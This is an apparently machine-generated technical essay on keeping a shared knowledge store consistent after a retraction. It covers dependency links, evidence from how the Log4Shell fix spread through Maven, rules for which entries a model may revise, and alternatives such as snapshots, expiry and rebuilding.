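|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 69% |
| 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 47% |
| 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 23% |

Perfect links would prevent 80% of the reads. At a recall of 0.84, finding the error in 10 days instead of 20 would raise the share prevented from 47% to 53%. Raising recall to 0.95 instead would bring it to 69%. Better records help more than faster detection in this example, but faster detection could help more if the chain is short or the error goes unnoticed for months.

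Real links do not go missing independently. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues had a model list the links in six sets of project notes, three times for each set. It found 414 of 426 links in total. All 12 omissions came from one set, where the model missed the same four links in each attempt, so repeating the search did not help. When omissions cluster like this, most of a store is well protected but one part is badly exposed, and average recall does not show which part.

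Heavy reuse causes a different problem. The links work, but a single retraction can make the store hard to use. If 6,000 entries rest on one definition, retracting it withdraws those entries, 60% of the store, until somebody re-checks them. The firm can reduce this work by re-checking in dependency order and stopping wherever an entry comes out unchanged, as build tools do. Suppose 60 entries rest on the definition directly and each has 99 further dependents. Re-checking the 60 takes 120,000 tokens. If 50 come out unchanged, their dependents can return to service without a re-check, leaving 990 more entries to re-check. The total is 2.1 million tokens instead of 12 million.

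Re-checking such an entry in advance takes 2,000 tokens, while retracting it later could take 12 million, so a check would save tokens on average if it has more than a 1 in 6,000 chance of catching an error. The store can count each entry's dependents from its links and send the entries with the most dependents for review first.

### How fast corrections spread through software

Software packages provide evidence from a much larger store than any memory experiment. Each package lists the packages it needs, so a program can follow the links between them. A flaw in one package may affect everything that includes it.

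Log4j is a Java library that programs use to write logs. Log4Shell, a flaw in it disclosed on 9 December 2021, allowed attackers to run their own code on affected systems. A week later, Google (2021) counted 35,863 affected packages in Maven Central, the main repository for Java, or more than 8% of the total. Only about 7,000 of them used the affected code directly. In more than 80%, the flaw was more than one level down the chain of dependencies, and in most it was five levels down. Google later learned that only one of the two components it had counted contained the flaw, and corrected the total to over 17,000 packages, about 4%. About half the packages on the first list had nothing to fix, so the error resembles an over-withdrawal.

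Most security flaws affect few packages. According to Google, the average advisory affects 2% of the packages in Maven Central, but the median affects less than 0.1%. In a store of 10,000 entries, those shares would be 200 entries and fewer than 10. If entries in shared stores depend on each other in a similar way, most retractions will need very little work and a few will account for nearly all of it.

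Maintainers fixed about 13% of the packages on Google's first list in under a week, but progress then slowed. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) followed the affected libraries until April 2023. The share whose latest version still had the flaw fell to 65% within three months but took 308 days to reach 50%. It fell more slowly for libraries further from Log4j in the dependency chain. Fifteen months after the disclosure, developers were still publishing new versions with the flaw, and 94% of these did not use Log4j directly. Only about 9% of the Java flaws in general had disappeared from the latest version of every downstream library.

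Fixes for other flaws also spread slowly. Yang-Smith and Abdellatif (2025), in *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven*, examined 3,362 flaws in data up to August 2024. In the most common case, a fix existed before the flaw became public, but direct dependents took a median of 151 days to adopt it. When the flaw became public before the fix, the median was 249 days. At 151 days per step, a correction would take about two years to pass through five levels of dependents if each maintainer waited for the one before.

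The delay arises because 99% of Java dependencies specify a single preferred version. When Log4j releases a fix, a package that specifies the old version normally keeps using it until its maintainer releases an update. Packages further down the dependency chain have to wait for that update or override the version themselves. The 2023 study simulated using a tool to replace each preferred version with a range of versions that pass compatibility tests. This removed the flaw from 90% of the affected library versions, or 46% when applied only to direct dependents.

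Some users never update. SC Media's *vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* reports that Sonatype, a security company, found the flaw in 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 and in 13% almost three years after its discovery. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* again reports 13% for 2025, or about 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. Progress seems to have stalled, although download counts do not show how many running systems are vulnerable. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* (2025), Sonatype uses the term "corrosive risk" for flaws that keep spreading after a fix exists.

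A shared store could correct itself much faster because one program controls every entry. When somebody retracts table S, that program can withdraw every entry recorded as depending on it within a second, without asking their authors. Corrections will still be delayed if readers copy entries into their own stores or bind them to old versions. The comparison with software is also imperfect because a package can include Log4j without ever running the faulty code, so some maintainers had good reason to wait.

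### How far a revision must reach

After a retraction, somebody has to decide which entries a model may edit. If the set is too small, stale entries remain, and if it is too large, the model may damage correct ones. Lin and colleagues derive a set that is large enough. It contains the premises that just changed, every derived entry that had already failed a check and is still unrepaired, and everything that depends on any of these, directly or indirectly.

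They prove that if a revision changes derived entries only inside this set, every entry outside it remains consistent with its supports. Each outside entry passed its check before the revision, and it still passes because none of its supports has changed; an entry with a changed support would be in the set. If every entry inside also passes after the revision, the whole store is consistent. The proof requires complete links and no circular support, but extra links only make the set larger.

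It is easy to overlook earlier failures that nobody repaired. Suppose the firm raised the margin M to 200 °C last month. D should have changed from 500 °C to 440 °C. It failed its check, but nobody repaired it. E still passes its own check, because 480 is below the 500 that D states. This week the firm revises H, the melting point of alloy L. Following links from H leads only to G, so a model would revise G and leave D and E wrong. Starting from both H and D gives the correct set to revise, which is D, E and G.

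Inside the set, a harmful edit can pass a check against the immediate supports. Suppose alloy K melts at 600 °C, the firm has corrected both tables, and the margin is 140 °C. C still lists 640 °C, but D already has the right limit, 460 °C. A model that edits D to agree with C will change it to 500 °C. D will then agree with its supports, but the store will have two wrong entries instead of one.

Lin and colleagues avoid this by accepting an edit only if the proposed versions of the entry and of every entry derived from it pass their checks. C fails against the tables, so the program rejects the edit to D. They prove that this rule never damages a correct entry when the links are complete, the checks are exact and each entry has only one correct value given its supports. They tested it on 130 edits proposed by DeepSeek Flash. Accepting every edit introduced new errors in 13 cases, checking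 each edit only against its immediate supports did so in 5, and their rule did so in none. Their rule also improved the notes in 67 cases, compared with 48 for a rule that rejected the whole proposal if any part failed. GLM-5.3-Flash made no harmful edits, so for that model the rule's only effect was to block some good ones.

A language model's checks can be wrong. Lin and colleagues show that, in this case, the probability of damaging an entry is at most the sum of the error rates of its own check and all the checks beneath it. An entry four steps above its premises, with two supports at each step, depends on 15 checks. If each wrongly passes a bad edit at most 1% of the time, the risk is at most 15%. At ten steps there are 1,023 checks, and the sum exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the risk. Important conclusions should therefore rest on short chains where possible.

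The experiments give only qualified support for restricting edits to dependents. In six sets of notes, each covering four projects, the premises changed twice. DeepSeek Flash left 18.8% of the items wrong when it could edit everything and then reviewed its own work, compared with 5.6% when it could edit only the dependents. GLM-5.3-Flash made no errors when it could edit everything, but left 2.8% wrong under the restriction because some links were missing. Finding the links also took enough tokens to make DeepSeek's restricted edits slightly more expensive overall. These notes were small enough for the models to read whole, which no model could do with a store of 10,000 entries.

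### Alternatives to links

The table compares ways to handle the same error, which arrived 20 days ago and has 200 dependents. It assumes that the store gains 100 entries a day, that readers use 5,000 entries a day, and that deriving an entry again takes 5,000 tokens:

| Method | Tokens | What it loses or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded links | 0.3 million a month, plus 0.4 million per retraction | Dependents beyond a missing link |
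| Re-checking everything written since the error arrived | 4 million per retraction | Little, but an older error takes more tokens |
| Returning to an earlier snapshot | Almost none | 1,800 good entries |
| Expiry after 30 days | 20 million a month | Errors that last until expiry or survive renewal |
| Rebuilding every month | 50 million a month | False premises |
| Re-checking at every use | 10 million a day | Errors that the check cannot detect |
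| Three separate stores | Three times as many for writing | Errors in shared sources |

Expiry dates and periodic rebuilding can remove an error that nobody has noticed, which links cannot do. Expiry works well for entries that go out of date on their own, such as prices. It works poorly for long chains if entries expire separately. When D expires, a reader may renew it by comparing it with C, which has not expired, and later renew C because it agrees with D. The premises have to expire first, then the entries derived from them, in order.

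Rebuilding avoids this by deriving everything again from the premises, including entries whose links nobody recorded. But it keeps every false premise and adds new mistakes. If a model gets one inference in a hundred wrong, each rebuild of 10,000 entries introduces about 100 errors. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* found that errors recurred more often after re-running only the affected steps than after re-running more of the work. Each configuration had only one run, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

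A snapshot is useful when an error is recent and the dependency links are unreliable. Restoring yesterday's snapshot loses about 100 entries and removes every dependent inside the store, whether or not its link was recorded. If the error is found after 20 days, the firm would lose 1,800 good entries, and separating them from the bad ones would mean re-checking all 2,000. Snapshots do not help with a premise that was true when somebody recorded it and became false later, because its dependents may go back to the first day.

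Re-checking at every use is the safest method when a dependable check exists. Lin and colleagues derive a more economical rule, which is to check only when the check is expected to prevent more loss than it adds. In their example, looking up an archived receipt adds 0.25 units of loss. The receipt prevents an expected loss of 0.375 in half the cases and 0.125 in the other half. The average loss is 0.25 with no lookups, 0.28 with a lookup every time (including a small amount for keeping the archive), and 0.22 with lookups only in the higher-stakes half.

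Separate stores limit how many readers each error can reach. If three stores each get an entry wrong 5% of the time, independently, at least two of them are wrong only 0.7% of the time. The stores lose this advantage if they use the same handbook, if their models make the same mistakes, or if writers copy entries from one store to another.

### Matching the design to the store

A store small enough for one reader to go through needs no links. Re-checking 100 entries takes 200,000 tokens, and a good model that sees every entry may do better than one that follows an incomplete list. If all the derived entries in a store follow exact rules, a program can maintain it by running the rules again, without a model. Lin and colleagues ran their own maintenance rules this way and reached zero errors with 332 rule evaluations and no model calls.

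Recorded justifications suit a large store that lasts for years, whose readers build on one another's conclusions and whose premises are retracted at least occasionally. Such a store can label most entries IN or OUT and keep full lists of environments only for a few critical conclusions. It should also date its entries, because some links will be missing. After a serious retraction, a model can re-check a random sample of the entries that were written after the premise arrived but that no chain of links connects to it. If a sample of 100 contains no dependents, the true share among the rest is probably below 3%. If it contains several, the firm should re-check all the unlinked entries from that period.

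The furnace operator needs one more safeguard, because a melted load cannot be undone. Before the operator runs program 3 on a new kind of part, a fresh reader should trace E back to its premises and check each step, even if E is IN. In the alloy store, this means checking three inferences, C, D and E, which takes 6,000 tokens. The check would catch a missing link that would have left E IN after both tables failed, but not two tables that are wrong in the same way, so for a first load the operator should also test a sample.
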